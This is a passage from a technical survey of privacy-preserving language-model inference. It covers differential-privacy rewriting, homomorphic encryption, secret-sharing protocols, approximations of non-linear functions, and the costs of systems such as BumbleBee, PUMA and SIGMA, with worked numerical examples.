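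The guarantee also covers only the tokens that the tagger marks. When an automatic tagger replaced the hand-made labels on the court judgments, the average attack success against DP-Fusion at $b=0.01$ rose from 27.4 to 38.3 per cent. Against plain redaction it rose from 27.7 to 51.2 per cent, so the tokens the tagger missed weakened DP-Fusion less than they weakened redaction.

### Who can still read the prompt

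In DP-Fusion, the machine that blends the predictions has the complete private document. The method therefore protects a hospital's records from patients who use its chatbot, but if the hospital rents the model from a host, the host can read the records in full. Noisy voting and InvisibleInk have the same limitation.

A client can protect a prompt by running DP-Fusion locally and sending the host only the paraphrase it outputs. On a laptop that generates 50 tokens per second, rewriting a 1,000-token document would take at least 20 seconds, whereas replacing names with false ones takes a few hundredths of a second. The client must also tag the sensitive phrases locally. *DP-Fusion-Lib*, the software that accompanies the paper, runs the model on the user's machine but calls an outside service to find those phrases.

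The alternative is to protect the runs themselves. *SPRINT* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) combines differential privacy with secure multi-party computation, which keeps the query confidential.

### An encrypted vote

*SecPE* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) runs an ensemble under fully homomorphic encryption. It combines prompts to make the answers harder to manipulate with small changes to the input. To classify a film review, for instance, the client attaches several unfinished sentences, such as "It was" and "All in all, it was", and the model chooses between "good" and "bad" for each. SecPE hides the prompts from the host, but because it adds no noise, it does not limit what a reader could infer from a published answer.

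With $m$ prompts, the client encrypts $m$ inputs and the host runs the model on each, so the amount of encryption, upload and inference grows by a factor of $m$. The host then adds the $m$ encrypted sets of scores, which takes little computation, and selects the label with the highest total. It makes this selection only once, whatever the value of $m$, and sends back one encrypted result.

Selecting the winner is easy on ordinary numbers but slow on encrypted ones, because the encryption scheme has no operation for comparing them. SecPE approximates each comparison by applying four polynomials of degree 9 in sequence. This uses most of the 21 successive multiplications the scheme allows before bootstrapping, so the host cannot do two comparisons in a row without bootstrapping between them.

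An earlier system, Phoenix, compares every score with every other by shifting the encrypted list one place at a time. SecPE uses fewer rounds. With eight scores, it compares the list with a copy shifted by one place, keeps the larger number at each position, then repeats this on the result with shifts of two and four. Every position now holds the maximum, and one more comparison shows which of the original scores equals it. For 256 labels this takes 9 rounds of comparison instead of 257, and Zhang and colleagues measured a 20.8-fold speedup for this step. In their breakdown of the full system, the gain was smaller, with the time falling from 2,060 to 891 seconds.

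The paper gives the ensemble's overhead, relative to encrypted inference with one prompt, as 2.5 per cent in its abstract and 3.8 per cent in its text. Neither figure can include several full runs performed one after another. If one encrypted run took 900 seconds and the selection took about the same, four runs and a selection would take about 4,500 seconds, 2.5 times the 1,800 seconds needed for one run and a selection. The overhead could be as small as reported only if the host processes the prompts together in almost the same time as one prompt, or if the figures exclude the additional runs.

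The ensemble made most answers more robust. On film reviews altered to mislead the model, accuracy under encryption rose from 53.8 per cent with one prompt to 61.3 per cent with several, but on unaltered reviews it fell from 93.7 to 93.0 per cent. On one of the six language tasks, the ensemble did worse on the altered texts too.

The 891-second selection protects the host and does nothing to hide the prompt. The client could decrypt the totals and find the largest almost instantly, but Zhang and colleagues keep this step on the host because the full scores can reveal information about the model's training data.

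## Two-party encrypted inference and its non-linear functions

In SecPE, the host selects the winning label under encryption, without the client's help. Two-party protocols involve the client in such steps. The client and the host run the model together, and during the computation each holds only a random-looking part of every number. The client learns the answer but not the host's weights, and the host learns neither the prompt nor the answer.

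Most later work builds on BOLT (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) or on BumbleBee, a faster system. Both use homomorphic encryption for matrix products and secret sharing for the non-linear functions, and both assume semi-honest parties.

### Adding and multiplying shared numbers

Additive secret sharing splits a number into two parts that reveal it only when added. Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. To share the number 7, the client draws a random number from 0 to 99, say 83, sends it to the host and keeps 24. The shares add to 107, which is 7 modulo 100. The host learns nothing from its share, because 83 was equally likely whatever the client's number was.

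The parties can add shared numbers without exchanging messages. If they have also shared 5 as 61 for the host and 44 for the client, the host adds 83 and 61 to get 44 modulo 100, and the client adds 24 and 44 to get 68. These new shares add up to 12 modulo 100, the sum of 7 and 5. The parties can also multiply a shared number by a number they both know if each multiplies its own share by it.

Multiplying two shared numbers $x$ and $y$ is harder, because each party lacks half of both. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, prepared in advance, which consists of random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c=ab$. The parties hold shares of all three, and neither knows any of them. They reveal the differences $\alpha=x-a$ and $\beta=y-b$ to each other and use the identity

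$$xy = c+\alpha b+\beta a+\alpha\beta .$$

With $x=7$, $y=5$, $a=30$ and $b=41$, the shared product $c$ is 1,230, or 30 modulo 100. The parties reveal $\alpha=77$ and $\beta=64$. The right-hand side is then $30+3157+1920+4928=10035$, or 35 modulo 100. Both parties now know $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so each can compute its share of the result alone. Revealing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is safe as long as the parties use each triple only once.

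One multiplication takes one round of communication, and a million independent multiplications can share that round. A chain of six multiplications, where each depends on the previous result, takes at least six rounds.

Real systems work modulo a power of two and store fractions as whole numbers. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works modulo $2^{64}$ and multiplies every value by $2^{18}$, so 1.5 becomes 393,216. The product of two such values contains the factor $2^{18}$ twice, and removing the extra one takes another exchange between the two parties. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls this step secure truncation.

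Triples come from the offline phase. *BumbleBee* (Lu, 2025) mentions a trusted third party as one possible source. Without one, the client and the host can make the triples themselves by oblivious transfer, in which one party has two messages and the other picks one to receive. The sender does not learn which message was picked, and the receiver does not learn the other message. Each transfer normally requires slow public-key cryptography, but *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that turn a small number of these transfers into a very large number of faster ones.

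The offline preparation is still a large part of the work. Shen and colleagues found that it required far more resources than the online phase, so they report the total for both phases.

### Matrix products in one round

The parties could use triples for matrix products as well, but they would need an enormous number. Homomorphic encryption is more suitable because the host knows its own weights. Let $W$ be a weight matrix and $x=x_c+x_s$ a vector, with $x_c$ the client's share and $x_s$ the host's. The parties multiply as follows:

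1. The client encrypts $x_c$ and sends it to the host.
2. The host adds $x_s$, multiplies the encrypted sum by $W$, subtracts a random vector $R$ and sends back the result.
3. The client decrypts it and keeps $Wx-R$ as its new share. The host keeps $R$.

This takes one round however large the matrix is. One encrypted message can also hold thousands of numbers, so the host can work on many of them in a single operation.

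In attention, the model multiplies queries by keys, and neither party knows either matrix. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SecDTD*, describe two solutions. BOLT multiplies two encrypted matrices, which takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted matrix by a known one. BumbleBee expands the product of the shares:

$$(Q_c+Q_s)(K_c+K_s)^{\top}=Q_cK_c^{\top}+Q_cK_s^{\top}+Q_sK_c^{\top}+Q_sK_s^{\top}.$$

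The client and the host each compute one term on their own, the client the first and the host the last. Each middle term combines one party's share with the other's, so the parties can compute it the same way as $Wx$, treating one share as the weights.

### Comparing numbers bit by bit

The non-linear functions require comparisons, which are hard to compute on shares. In arithmetic modulo 100, let 50 to 99 stand for the negative numbers −50 to −1. Suppose the host's share is 83. If the client's share is 24, the shared number is 7, but if the client's share is 4, the shared number is 87, which stands for −13. The sign therefore depends on whether the two shares add up to at least 100, which happens exactly when the client's share is greater than 99 − 83 = 16.

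Finding the sign thus means comparing a number only the client knows with one only the host knows. Cryptographers call this the millionaires' problem, after two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they own.

A common protocol for comparing two numbers cuts each into small blocks of bits, such as 16 blocks of four bits for a 64-bit number. The parties compare each pair of corresponding blocks by oblivious transfer, then merge the results. The most significant block in which the numbers differ determines which is larger. Merging 16 results in pairs takes four stages, each with its own messages. The result is a 1 or 0 split between the parties so that neither can read it, and using it to choose between two values takes another exchange.

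In an example from Cai and colleagues, sorting 256 shared numbers by a standard method requires 4,608 comparisons and 9,216 selections. This took over 18 seconds on a 200 megabit-per-second connection with an 80 ms delay. An ordinary processor sorts 256 readable numbers in about ten microseconds.

### GELU in three pieces

BOLT treats GELU as exactly zero for large negative inputs and exactly $x$ for large positive ones, and uses a fourth-degree polynomial $P$ in between:

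$$\mathrm{GELU}(x)\approx\begin{cases}0 & x<-2.7\\ \tfrac{x}{2}+P(|x|) & |x|\le 2.7\\ x & x>2.7.\end{cases}$$

The coefficients of $P$ are fixed public numbers. The polynomial can use $|x|$ because $\mathrm{GELU}(x)-x/2$ is the same for $x$ and $-x$, so it only has to fit half the range. The jump at the lower boundary is small, since $\mathrm{GELU}(-2.7)$ is −0.009. *Secure Transformer Generation with Encrypted KV-Cache Reuse* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026) adopts BOLT's non-linear protocols with the boundaries at ±3.2, where the error is about −0.002.

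Neither party may learn which piece applies, so they evaluate the polynomial for every input and then select the correct result. Selecting takes two comparisons, one for the sign of $x$ and one for whether $|x|$ exceeds 2.7. The polynomial takes three multiplications of shared numbers, to obtain $x^2$, then $|x|\cdot x^2$ and $x^2\cdot x^2$. Both parties know the coefficients, so each can multiply its shares by them locally. Zhang and colleagues note that writing the polynomial as one quadratic inside another saves a round.

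BumbleBee's approximation has four pieces and goes up to the sixth degree. Shen and colleagues instead use only quadratics but more of them, four between −5 and 3. The parties first use five comparisons to select the right coefficients, which stay hidden, and then evaluate a single quadratic. For $x=2$ the selected one gives

$$-0.3649+1.2358\cdot 2-0.0384\cdot 4=1.953,$$

while the true value is 1.954. The largest error anywhere in the range is 0.012. In a small model with 128 experts, this version of GELU needed 44 per cent less communication than BumbleBee's, but on a fast local network it was only 11 per cent quicker.

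### Softmax by repeated squaring

For softmax, the parties first find the largest attention score in each row and subtract it from all the others, which prevents very large exponentials. Finding the largest of 128 scores takes 127 comparisons in seven stages, arranged like a knockout tournament.

They then need the exponential of each score. BumbleBee uses

$$e^x\approx\left(1+\frac{x}{2^n}\right)^{2^n},$$

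which takes $n$ squarings, one after another. For $x=-1$ and $n=2$, the parties start with 0.75 and square it twice, which gives 0.316. With $n=6$ they start with 0.984 and square it six times, which gives 0.365. The true value is 0.368.

Softmax partly corrects such errors because it divides by the sum. For scores of 2, 1 and −1, the results are:

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
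| Exact | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| $n=6$ | 70.9% | 25.9% | 3.3% |
| $n=2$ | 75.7% | 24.0% | 0.3% |

With only two squarings, the third token loses more than nine-tenths of its weight. Very negative inputs cause a worse problem. At $x=-8$ and $n=2$, the formula gives $(-1)^4=1$, although the true value is 0.0003. The protocol therefore has to replace the result with zero for inputs below a cut-off, which takes one comparison per score. BumbleBee sets the cut-off at −13 for $n=6$, and with $n=2$ it would have to be near −4.

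Zhang and colleagues describe a different method, which splits off powers of two. In this method, $x=-z\ln 2+p$, where $z$ is a whole number and $p$ is between $-\ln 2$ and 0, so $e^x=e^p/2^z$. A quadratic is accurate enough for $e^p$. For $x=-1$, $z$ is 1 and $p$ is −0.307, so $e^p$ is 0.736, and halving it gives 0.368. The parties cannot read $z$, so they use its hidden bits to select how far to shift $e^p$ right.

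The parties can add up the exponentials in each row without communicating. They then need the reciprocal of each row's sum $d$, which they can compute from a rough first guess $y$ by repeating $y\leftarrow y(2-dy)$. This uses only multiplication and subtraction.

### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation needs no exponentials. The parties compute the mean without communicating, then square each entry's distance from it to get the variance $v$. The difficult step is $1/\sqrt v$, for which they can improve a guess by repeating

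$$y\leftarrow\tfrac12\,y\,(3-v\,y^2).$$

For $v=4$ and a first guess of 0.4, this gives 0.472, then 0.498, then 0.49998, compared with the true value of 0.5. Each repetition adds rounds because its three multiplications must be done in sequence, but each token's vector needs only one inverse square root.

### The count for one short text

Researchers usually test these systems on BERT-base, a model from 2018 with 110 million parameters, which classifies text rather than writing it. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and its feed-forward blocks apply GELU to 3,072 numbers per token. For a text of 128 tokens, it therefore computes

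$$12\times128\times3072\approx4.7\text{ million GELU values}$$

and

$$12\times12\times128\times128\approx2.4\text{ million exponentials}.$$

With BOLT's polynomial for GELU and six squarings for each exponential, the main operations are:

| Step | Number of results | Comparisons | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 4.7 million | 9.4 million | 14.2 million |
| Row maximum | 18,432 | 2.3 million | |
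| Exponential | 2.4 million | 2.4 million | 14.2 million |
| Reciprocal | 18,432 | | a few per result |
| Inverse square root | 3,072 | | a few per result |

The parties can process all the GELU values in a layer at once, so the number of values affects the amount of data they exchange more than the number of communication rounds. But the layers have to run one after another.

In tests by Cai and colleagues, BumbleBee took 209 seconds for such a text on a fast local network and a 64-core processor. Without protection, such a processor can finish the matrix products, about 22 billion operations, in well under a second. In the later paper *DegreeSpar*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) timed BumbleBee's software on an image classifier with the same number of layers, and the non-linear functions took about 250 of the 373 seconds.

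BumbleBee can also run LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. Its reported times for generating one token range from about 8 minutes to almost 14 minutes (832 seconds), with 5.6 GB of traffic in the slower case. At these speeds, a 100-token answer would take between 13 and 23 hours.

Even so, BumbleBee is more than ten times as fast as Iron, a 2022 system that also combines homomorphic encryption with secret sharing. It is three times as fast as BOLT and uses a tenth of the communication. Shen and colleagues excluded MPCFormer, from 2023, from their comparison of two-party systems because it relies on a trusted dealer to distribute its random numbers.

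The client needs a powerful machine as well. Shen and colleagues gave each party 64 virtual processor cores and 128 GB of memory. They also mention Nimbus, a system in which the host sends its encrypted weights to the client beforehand. This would have required up to 30 GB of memory on the client for the mixture-of-experts models they studied.

### Using lower degrees

Both approximations become cheaper if they are less accurate. Cai and colleagues measured by how much for *DegreeSpar*:

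| Exponential | Time | GELU polynomial | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 squarings | 34.79 s | degree 6 | 31.01 s |
| 4 squarings | 25.77 s | degree 4 | 16.98 s |
| 2 squarings | 13.32 s | degree 2 | 7.60 s |

Squaring time fell in proportion to the number of squarings, from 32.21 to 10.74 seconds, while the cut-off comparison took 2.58 seconds in every case. For GELU, the quadratic needs one squaring and no other multiplication. In the sixth-degree version, multiplications took 17.79 seconds, more than comparisons and squarings combined.

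Switching the image classifier to two squarings and a quadratic lowered its accuracy from 81.40 to 78.12 per cent. Cai and colleagues raised it to 81.28 per cent by retraining the model to tolerate the errors. During training, they added noise to the softmax inputs for which the approximation is worst and smoothed the jumps between the pieces of GELU. The deployed model uses neither technique, so they don't slow down queries.

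The full DegreeSpar system also drops tokens and removes parts of the feed-forward blocks. On film reviews of 128 tokens, it cut BERT-base's inference time from 604 to 111 seconds, and accuracy rose from 91.74 to 92.68 per cent. On reviews of 512 tokens, the time fell from 5,577 to 1,035 seconds and accuracy from 92.65 to 91.40 per cent. In a smaller image model, lower degrees accounted for 42 per cent of the total saving and dropping tokens for 54 per cent.

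The host has to do the retraining, because only the host has the weights. This is a minor task for a small classifier, but for a large commercial model it would mean training and testing a second version for private queries. The tests used only classifiers, so they do not show how well a model with such coarse approximations would generate text.

### Dropping tokens before softmax

Many tokens contribute little to the classification of a text, and a model can drop them partway through. Without encryption, developers usually do this after attention, because the matrix products later in each layer account for 73 per cent of the work. Cai and colleagues' *SecDTD* found that encryption reduces these products' share to 34 per cent and greatly increases the work of computing softmax. Their system therefore drops tokens before softmax.

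The difficulty is that models normally use the results of softmax to judge which tokens matter. SecDTD instead scores each entry $x_{ij}$ of the raw attention matrix as

$$\frac{x_{ij}-m_i}{m_i^2},$$

where $m_i$ is the largest entry in row $i$. The parties need that maximum for softmax anyway, so the score adds only a subtraction, a reciprocal and some multiplications. The exponential, which SecDTD avoids at this point, accounts for more than 80 per cent of softmax's running time.

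The parties then find the median score and drop the tokens below it. Because the full order of the scores isn't needed, SecDTD avoids sorting them. It compares all the scores with their average, works out which side the median is on, and repeats the search on that side. It hides the excluded scores with a shared mask rather than removing them, so neither party sees which ones remain. For 256 tokens, this took 339 comparisons in one test, against 4,608 for sorting.

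Three such steps cut the number of tokens in BERT-base from 128 to 64, 32 and finally 16. On a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, BumbleBee's time on a local network fell from 209 to 62 seconds, and accuracy stayed at about 90.5 per cent. The largest speedup, 4.47 times, was for BOLT on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on that test fell from 84.69 to 83.76 per cent, although the paper's abstract describes the speedup as lossless.

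Dropping tokens can also leak information. CipherPrune, an earlier system, drops every token below a fixed score, so the number of tokens that remain depends on the text, and both parties can see that number. SecDTD always keeps half the tokens. The number of steps in its median search still varies, but SecDTD starts each search from a randomly chosen score, which makes the step count harder to connect with a particular text.

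Dropping tokens in this way may be harder for a model that writes text. A chatbot asked about one date in a contract needs the token with that date, but an early layer may not yet have identified it as important.

### Reusing an encrypted cache

BERT processes a whole text in one pass, but a chatbot needs a separate pass for every token it generates. BOLT cannot keep encrypted keys and values between passes, so it has to reprocess the prompt and the answer so far for each new token. Zhang and colleagues' CryptoGen keeps an encrypted KV cache on the host.

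The main problem is how to arrange numbers inside the encrypted messages. Each message in CryptoGen has 8,192 slots. While reading the prompt, the system puts the same feature of many tokens next to each other, which fills the slots well. During decoding there is only one new token, and this arrangement would spread its 768 numbers thinly across many messages. CryptoGen therefore switches to grouping all of a token's numbers together. For a prompt of 128 tokens, this reduces one of the smaller matrix products from 768 encrypted multiplications per new token to 64.

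Encrypted numbers also contain noise, which grows with each operation and eventually makes them unreadable. When a cached message is close to this point, the host adds a random mask to it and sends the masked message to the client. The client decrypts it, re-encrypts it and returns it, and the host removes the mask. This exchange serves the same purpose as bootstrapping, and it took less than 1 per cent of the running time for texts of up to 512 tokens.

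Zhang and colleagues timed one layer of GPT-2, a text-writing model about the size of BERT-base:

| Tokens so far | BOLT | CryptoGen |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.9 s | 9.6 s |
| 128 | 28.4 s | 16.5 s |
| 256 | 81.1 s | 33.8 s |
| 512 | 225.7 s | 65.6 s |

According to this table, CryptoGen is 1.7 to 3.4 times as fast as BOLT for texts of 128 to 512 tokens. The paper's headline figure for complete runs is 4.4 to 7.6 times. GPT-2 has 12 layers, so at 512 tokens CryptoGen still needs about 13 minutes for each new token, and BOLT would need about 45 minutes.

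The non-linear functions account for little of CryptoGen's time. At 512 tokens they take 2.3 of the 65.6 seconds, while the two matrix products in attention, where both matrices are encrypted, take 56.7. One reason is that each step applies GELU and normalisation to a single token. Another is probably that Zhang and colleagues ran the tests on one workstation, where messages arrive almost instantly. The share of time spent on non-linear functions therefore depends on the design and the network, and a system with a cache may gain more from better encrypted multiplication than from a simpler GELU.

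### Fewer conversions

Every switch between homomorphic encryption and secret sharing sends data over the network. A layer has several switches because matrix products and non-linear functions alternate. Some matrix products, however, follow each other with no non-linear function in between. After softmax, for example, the model multiplies the result by the values and then by another weight matrix.

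BLB, the system in *Breaking the Layer Barrier* (2025), merges neighbouring steps of this kind and keeps the numbers encrypted throughout. It sends 21 times less data than BOLT, but longer encrypted calculations need larger ciphertexts, so each operation takes the host more computation.

EncFormer makes each conversion smaller. Its encryption scheme can hold a complex number in each slot, but earlier systems transferred only the real part. EncFormer puts ordinary numbers in both the real and imaginary parts, so each ciphertext carries twice as many. It also arranges each step's output in the form the next step needs, since rearranging encrypted numbers is slow.

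Zhu and colleagues compared EncFormer with three earlier systems on BERT and GPT-2 models, using graphics processors:

| Compared with | Reduction in data sent | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| BOLT | 30.4 times | 9.8 times |
| BumbleBee | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| BLB | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |

The gains over the more recent systems are modest. The data figures also cover only the online phase and exclude anything the parties exchange while preparing random numbers. EncFormer does not require retraining or dropping tokens, and its accuracy on three language tests was close to that of the unprotected model.

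### Hiding which expert runs

Nuriyev and Kulp showed that most of the text can be recovered from the choice of experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Two-party protocols normally avoid this leak by running every expert and selecting the right result afterwards, which loses the computational savings of running only some of them.

SecMoE selects the weights first and then runs one expert. The client and the host compute the router's scores as shared numbers and turn them into a list with a 1 for the chosen expert and a 0 for each of the others. The client encrypts its share of the list, and the host adds its own share. The host now has an encrypted list $t$ that it cannot read, and it computes

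$$W=\sum_i t_i W_i$$

over the weight matrices $W_i$ of all the experts. If four experts had the single weights 3, 8, 5 and 2 and the hidden list were (0, 0, 1, 0), the sum would be an encrypted 5. The host then applies the encrypted weights to the token's encrypted vector.

The host still uses all the weights when it forms the sum, but it does not exchange messages with the client for each expert. Shen and colleagues ran eight tokens through two models on a local network, with one expert chosen per token:

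| Model | Experts | Time, all experts (BumbleBee) | Time, SecMoE | Data, all experts | Data, SecMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-Small | 32 | 3.5 min | 2.0 min | 2.0 GB | 0.8 GB |
| MoE-Small | 128 | 9.8 min | 2.5 min | 5.8 GB | 0.8 GB |
| Switch-Base | 32 | 7.9 min | 7.4 min | 6.0 GB | 2.1 GB |
| Switch-Base | 128 | 32.3 min | 12.1 min | 19.1 GB | 2.9 GB |

Switch-Base with 128 experts has seven billion parameters. On Switch-Base with 32 experts, SecMoE is hardly faster, because multiplying two encrypted matrices takes longer than multiplying an encrypted matrix by known weights. Its speed advantage grows with the number of experts. Shen and colleagues could not test 256 experts, the number in DeepSeek-V3, because their machines ran out of memory. Large models also tend to choose several experts for each token, which would add to SecMoE's computation.

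### Leaving the non-linear functions to the client

If the weights are public, the client can compute the non-linear functions itself. *CipherGenome* (Yang and Liu, 2026) does this with a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that reads DNA sequences. The experts contain 95.8 per cent of the parameters. The client keeps the rest, including attention and the router, and outsources only the experts' matrix products to outside servers.

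To encrypt a number $M$, the client uses a public random number $A$, a secret $s$ and a small random error $e$, and sends

$$B=-As+e+M.$$

The server multiplies by its weight $W$ and returns $WB$. The client adds $WAs$, which leaves $WM+We$, the desired product plus a small error. Suppose the client wants to multiply 5 by a weight of 3. It scales 5 to 500 and sends $-148+1+500=353$, using $A=37$, $s=4$ and $e=1$. The server returns 1,059. The client adds $3\cdot37\cdot4=444$ to get 1,503, divides by 100 and rounds the result to 15. The real system does this with long vectors and much larger numbers, which makes the secret hard to find.

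Each expert multiplies its input by two matrices, applies SiLU and multiplies the result by a third matrix. After the first two multiplications, the client decrypts the results, applies SiLU exactly, encrypts the new numbers with a fresh secret and sends them back. This method needs no polynomial approximation, comparison protocol or bootstrapping. With two exchanges in each of 24 layers, a prompt takes 48 rounds.

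The product $WA$ doesn't depend on the input, so the client can download it once and reuse it. This reduced the time for 1,024 tokens from 24.28 to 6.85 seconds, about 5 times the 1.33 seconds the same model took without encryption. Rounding the weights to eight bits lowered the time further, to 5.03 seconds.

Yang and Liu also tested the protection. A server hosting one expert with unencrypted inputs could recover 99.8 per cent of the tokens in the first layer. With encryption, it did no better than always guessing the most common token. The number of tokens sent to each expert remained visible, and from these counts a classifier identified which of 16 groups the source organism belonged to 54.9 per cent of the time. When the client padded every expert's batch to the size of the largest in that layer, the classifier's accuracy fell to 8.9 per cent, close to the 6.25 per cent expected from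 guessing. The padding raised the time to 8.23 seconds.

The low overhead depends on a fast connection. The 6.85-second run sent about 9 MB per token, or 9 GB for the whole sequence, between programs running on the same two H100 GPUs. Sending that much data over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take over 70 seconds. Compression reduced the traffic to 5.4 MB per token, but sending the whole sequence would still take about 45 seconds.

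The client also needs a GPU, where it used up to 6.3 GiB of memory, and must run attention over the whole sequence. Yang and Liu suggest using the same method for language models with public weights, but they have not yet extended it to generating text token by token.

A company that wants to keep its weights secret could not use this method. The client sees the inputs and outputs of each matrix, so with enough examples it could solve linear equations for the weights. BOLT and BumbleBee prevent this by keeping the intermediate results secret-shared, which is why they need comparison protocols and polynomial approximations for functions that the client could otherwise compute quickly.

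## Faster protocols that rely on a third party

Two-party protocols are slow largely because the client and the host each hold only one share of every number, so they need homomorphic encryption or oblivious transfer to multiply and compare. A third party can remove most of this work, either by joining the computation as another server or by preparing random values in advance. The prompt then stays private only as long as the third party does not combine its data with another party's.

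### Three servers with overlapping shares

*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) splits every number, including the model's weights, into three random-looking parts and gives each of three servers a different pair of them. This is called replicated secret sharing. One server alone learns nothing, but any two servers together have all three parts.

Suppose the servers want to multiply 7 by 5 in arithmetic modulo 100. They have split 7 into 45, 80 and 82, and 5 into 61, 12 and 32. Multiplying out the two sums gives nine products of parts, and for each of the nine, some server holds both factors:

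| Server | Parts of 7 | Parts of 5 | Products it adds up | Result modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45, 80 | 61, 12 | 45·61 + 80·61 + 45·12 | 65 |
| B | 80, 82 | 12, 32 | 80·12 + 82·12 + 80·32 | 4 |
| C | 82, 45 | 32, 61 | 82·32 + 45·32 + 82·61 | 66 |

The results add up to 135, or 35 modulo 100, and no server has sent a message yet. Each server now has one part of the answer but needs two for the next step. It adds a random number to its part to hide what it computed, then sends the sum to a neighbour. The three random numbers add up to zero, and the servers generate them from seeds they agreed on earlier.

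With two parties, the same multiplication uses up a Beaver triple, and each party sends two numbers. Here each server sends one number and needs no triple. The saving is greater for matrix products, because a server can add up thousands of products before sending anything. Each server sends only one 8-byte number for an entry that takes 4,096 multiplications, even if both matrices are secret. PUMA therefore needs no homomorphic encryption.

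The non-linear functions still require comparisons and polynomial approximations much like BumbleBee's. For a 128-token text on BERT-base, PUMA took 33.9 seconds and sent 10.8 GB. BumbleBee took 209 seconds in tests by Cai and colleagues, which used different machines.

With LLaMA-7B and a prompt of eight tokens, PUMA took 200 seconds to generate one token and 365 seconds to generate two. Each further token thus adds about 164 seconds and 2.1 GB of traffic. A 100-token answer would take about four and a half hours, compared with 13 to 23 hours for BumbleBee.

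Dong and colleagues ran this test on a local network with a round trip of 0.1 ms and a bandwidth they give as "20GB", presumably 20 gigabits per second. At that speed, sending 2.1 GB takes less than a second. Network delay could account for the rest only if each token needed more than a million rounds of messages, so the servers probably spent most of the 164 seconds computing. Each server also needs 112 GB of memory to hold seven billion weights, because it stores two 8-byte parts of every weight. Plain inference at 16 bits needs 14 GB.

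### Comparing numbers with prepared keys

*Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, SIGMA, with only two computing parties. A third party, the dealer, prepares random material before the prompt exists and then takes no further part. The dealer supplies triples for matrix products and function secret sharing keys for the non-linear functions. Function secret sharing splits a function into two keys, neither of which reveals the function on its own. Each party applies its key to the same input, and the two outputs add up to the function's value.

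Both parties have to know the input, but the numbers inside the model must stay secret. SIGMA solves this with a random mask. To test whether a hidden number $x$ is negative:

1. The dealer picks a random mask $r$ in advance and gives each party a share of it. It also gives each party a key for the function "subtract $r$ and check whether the result is negative".
2. During the computation, each party adds its share of $r$ to its share of $x$, and the two exchange these sums. Both now know $x+r$, which reveals nothing about $x$ because $r$ is random.
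3. Each party evaluates its key on $x+r$ without sending any further messages. The outputs are shares of the answer.

Pentyala, Golob and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* using plain tables as keys. In the following smaller, similar example, all arithmetic is modulo 10, the numbers 5 to 9 stand for −5 to −1, and the mask is 4.

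| Opened value $x+r$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden number $x$ | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −5 |
| Negative? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Client's key | 3 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Host's key | 8 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 5 |

The dealer fills in the client's key at random, then chooses the host's key so that the two entries in each column add up to the answer modulo 10. Each party gets only its own key. If the hidden number is −2, the parties open 2. The client reads 0 and the host reads 1, which add up to 1, so the number is negative. If the hidden number is 3, they open 7 and read 2 and 8, which add up to 0 modulo 10, so the number is not negative. Neither party learns the answer, but both can use their shares of it in the next step.

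A table for 64-bit numbers would be too large to store, so real keys are compressed. A key consists of a random seed and a short correction for each bit of the input, about 1 KB in total. To evaluate it, a party expands the seed down a binary tree, going left or right according to the bits of the opened value. The two parties' trees differ only along the path to a secret threshold, which depends on the mask. The point where the opened value leaves that path determines the result of the comparison, and everything below it cancels when the parties' outputs are added. Each evaluation takes 63 sequential encryption steps, but a GPU can process many comparisons in parallel.

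SIGMA reduces communication but requires more computation and preparation. In the version for ordinary processors, computing one GELU value requires 58 bytes of communication and 1.43 KB of key material. On GPT-2, SIGMA sent 0.82 GB and took 1.5 seconds, while CrypTen, an earlier dealer-based system without function secret sharing, sent 8.34 GB and took 20.5 seconds.

### What the online time leaves out

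Gupta and colleagues ran SIGMA on two machines, each with one A6000 GPU, over a 9.4 gigabit-per-second local network. The figures in the table are for one pass over 128 tokens, which produces one new token.

| | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Online time | 23.1 s | 37.6 s |
| Data sent online | 12.1 GB | 18.9 GB |
| Size of the keys | 255 GB | 419 GB |
| Time to generate the keys | 20.1 s | 40.6 s |
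| Time to deliver the keys | 217 s | 357 s |

Gupta and colleagues report that SIGMA takes 27 seconds with a 7-billion-parameter model, 73 times as long as the 0.37 seconds for plain inference. That figure covers only the online phase, which is less than a tenth of the total time. With key generation and delivery included, the factor is about 700.

The parties can use each key only once. If they used the mask of 4 for both −2 and 3, they would reveal 2 and 7, and both parties would learn that the hidden numbers differ by 5. Every pass therefore needs 255 GB of new keys, even if the prompt is the same.

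The dealer can deliver keys overnight so that users don't have to wait for them, but the keys take up a lot of storage. A 10 TB disk holds enough for only 39 passes of the 7-billion-parameter model. The keys also slow the online phase. On BERT-large, copying them from main memory to the GPU took half the running time, while communication took 28 per cent.

A client on an ordinary internet connection would struggle to act as one of the two parties. At 305 megabits per second with a 60 ms delay, the online phase for Llama2-7B took 5.7 minutes. Downloading the keys at that speed would take almost two hours. It would be more practical for the client to send shares of its prompt to two servers in data centres, which then run the protocol between them.

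Published timings often exclude the preparation phase. Pentyala and colleagues won a 2026 competition with a system that predicts how strongly a secret drug binds to a protein. The system took less than 10 ms per prediction, but the organisers timed only the online phase.

### Smaller keys

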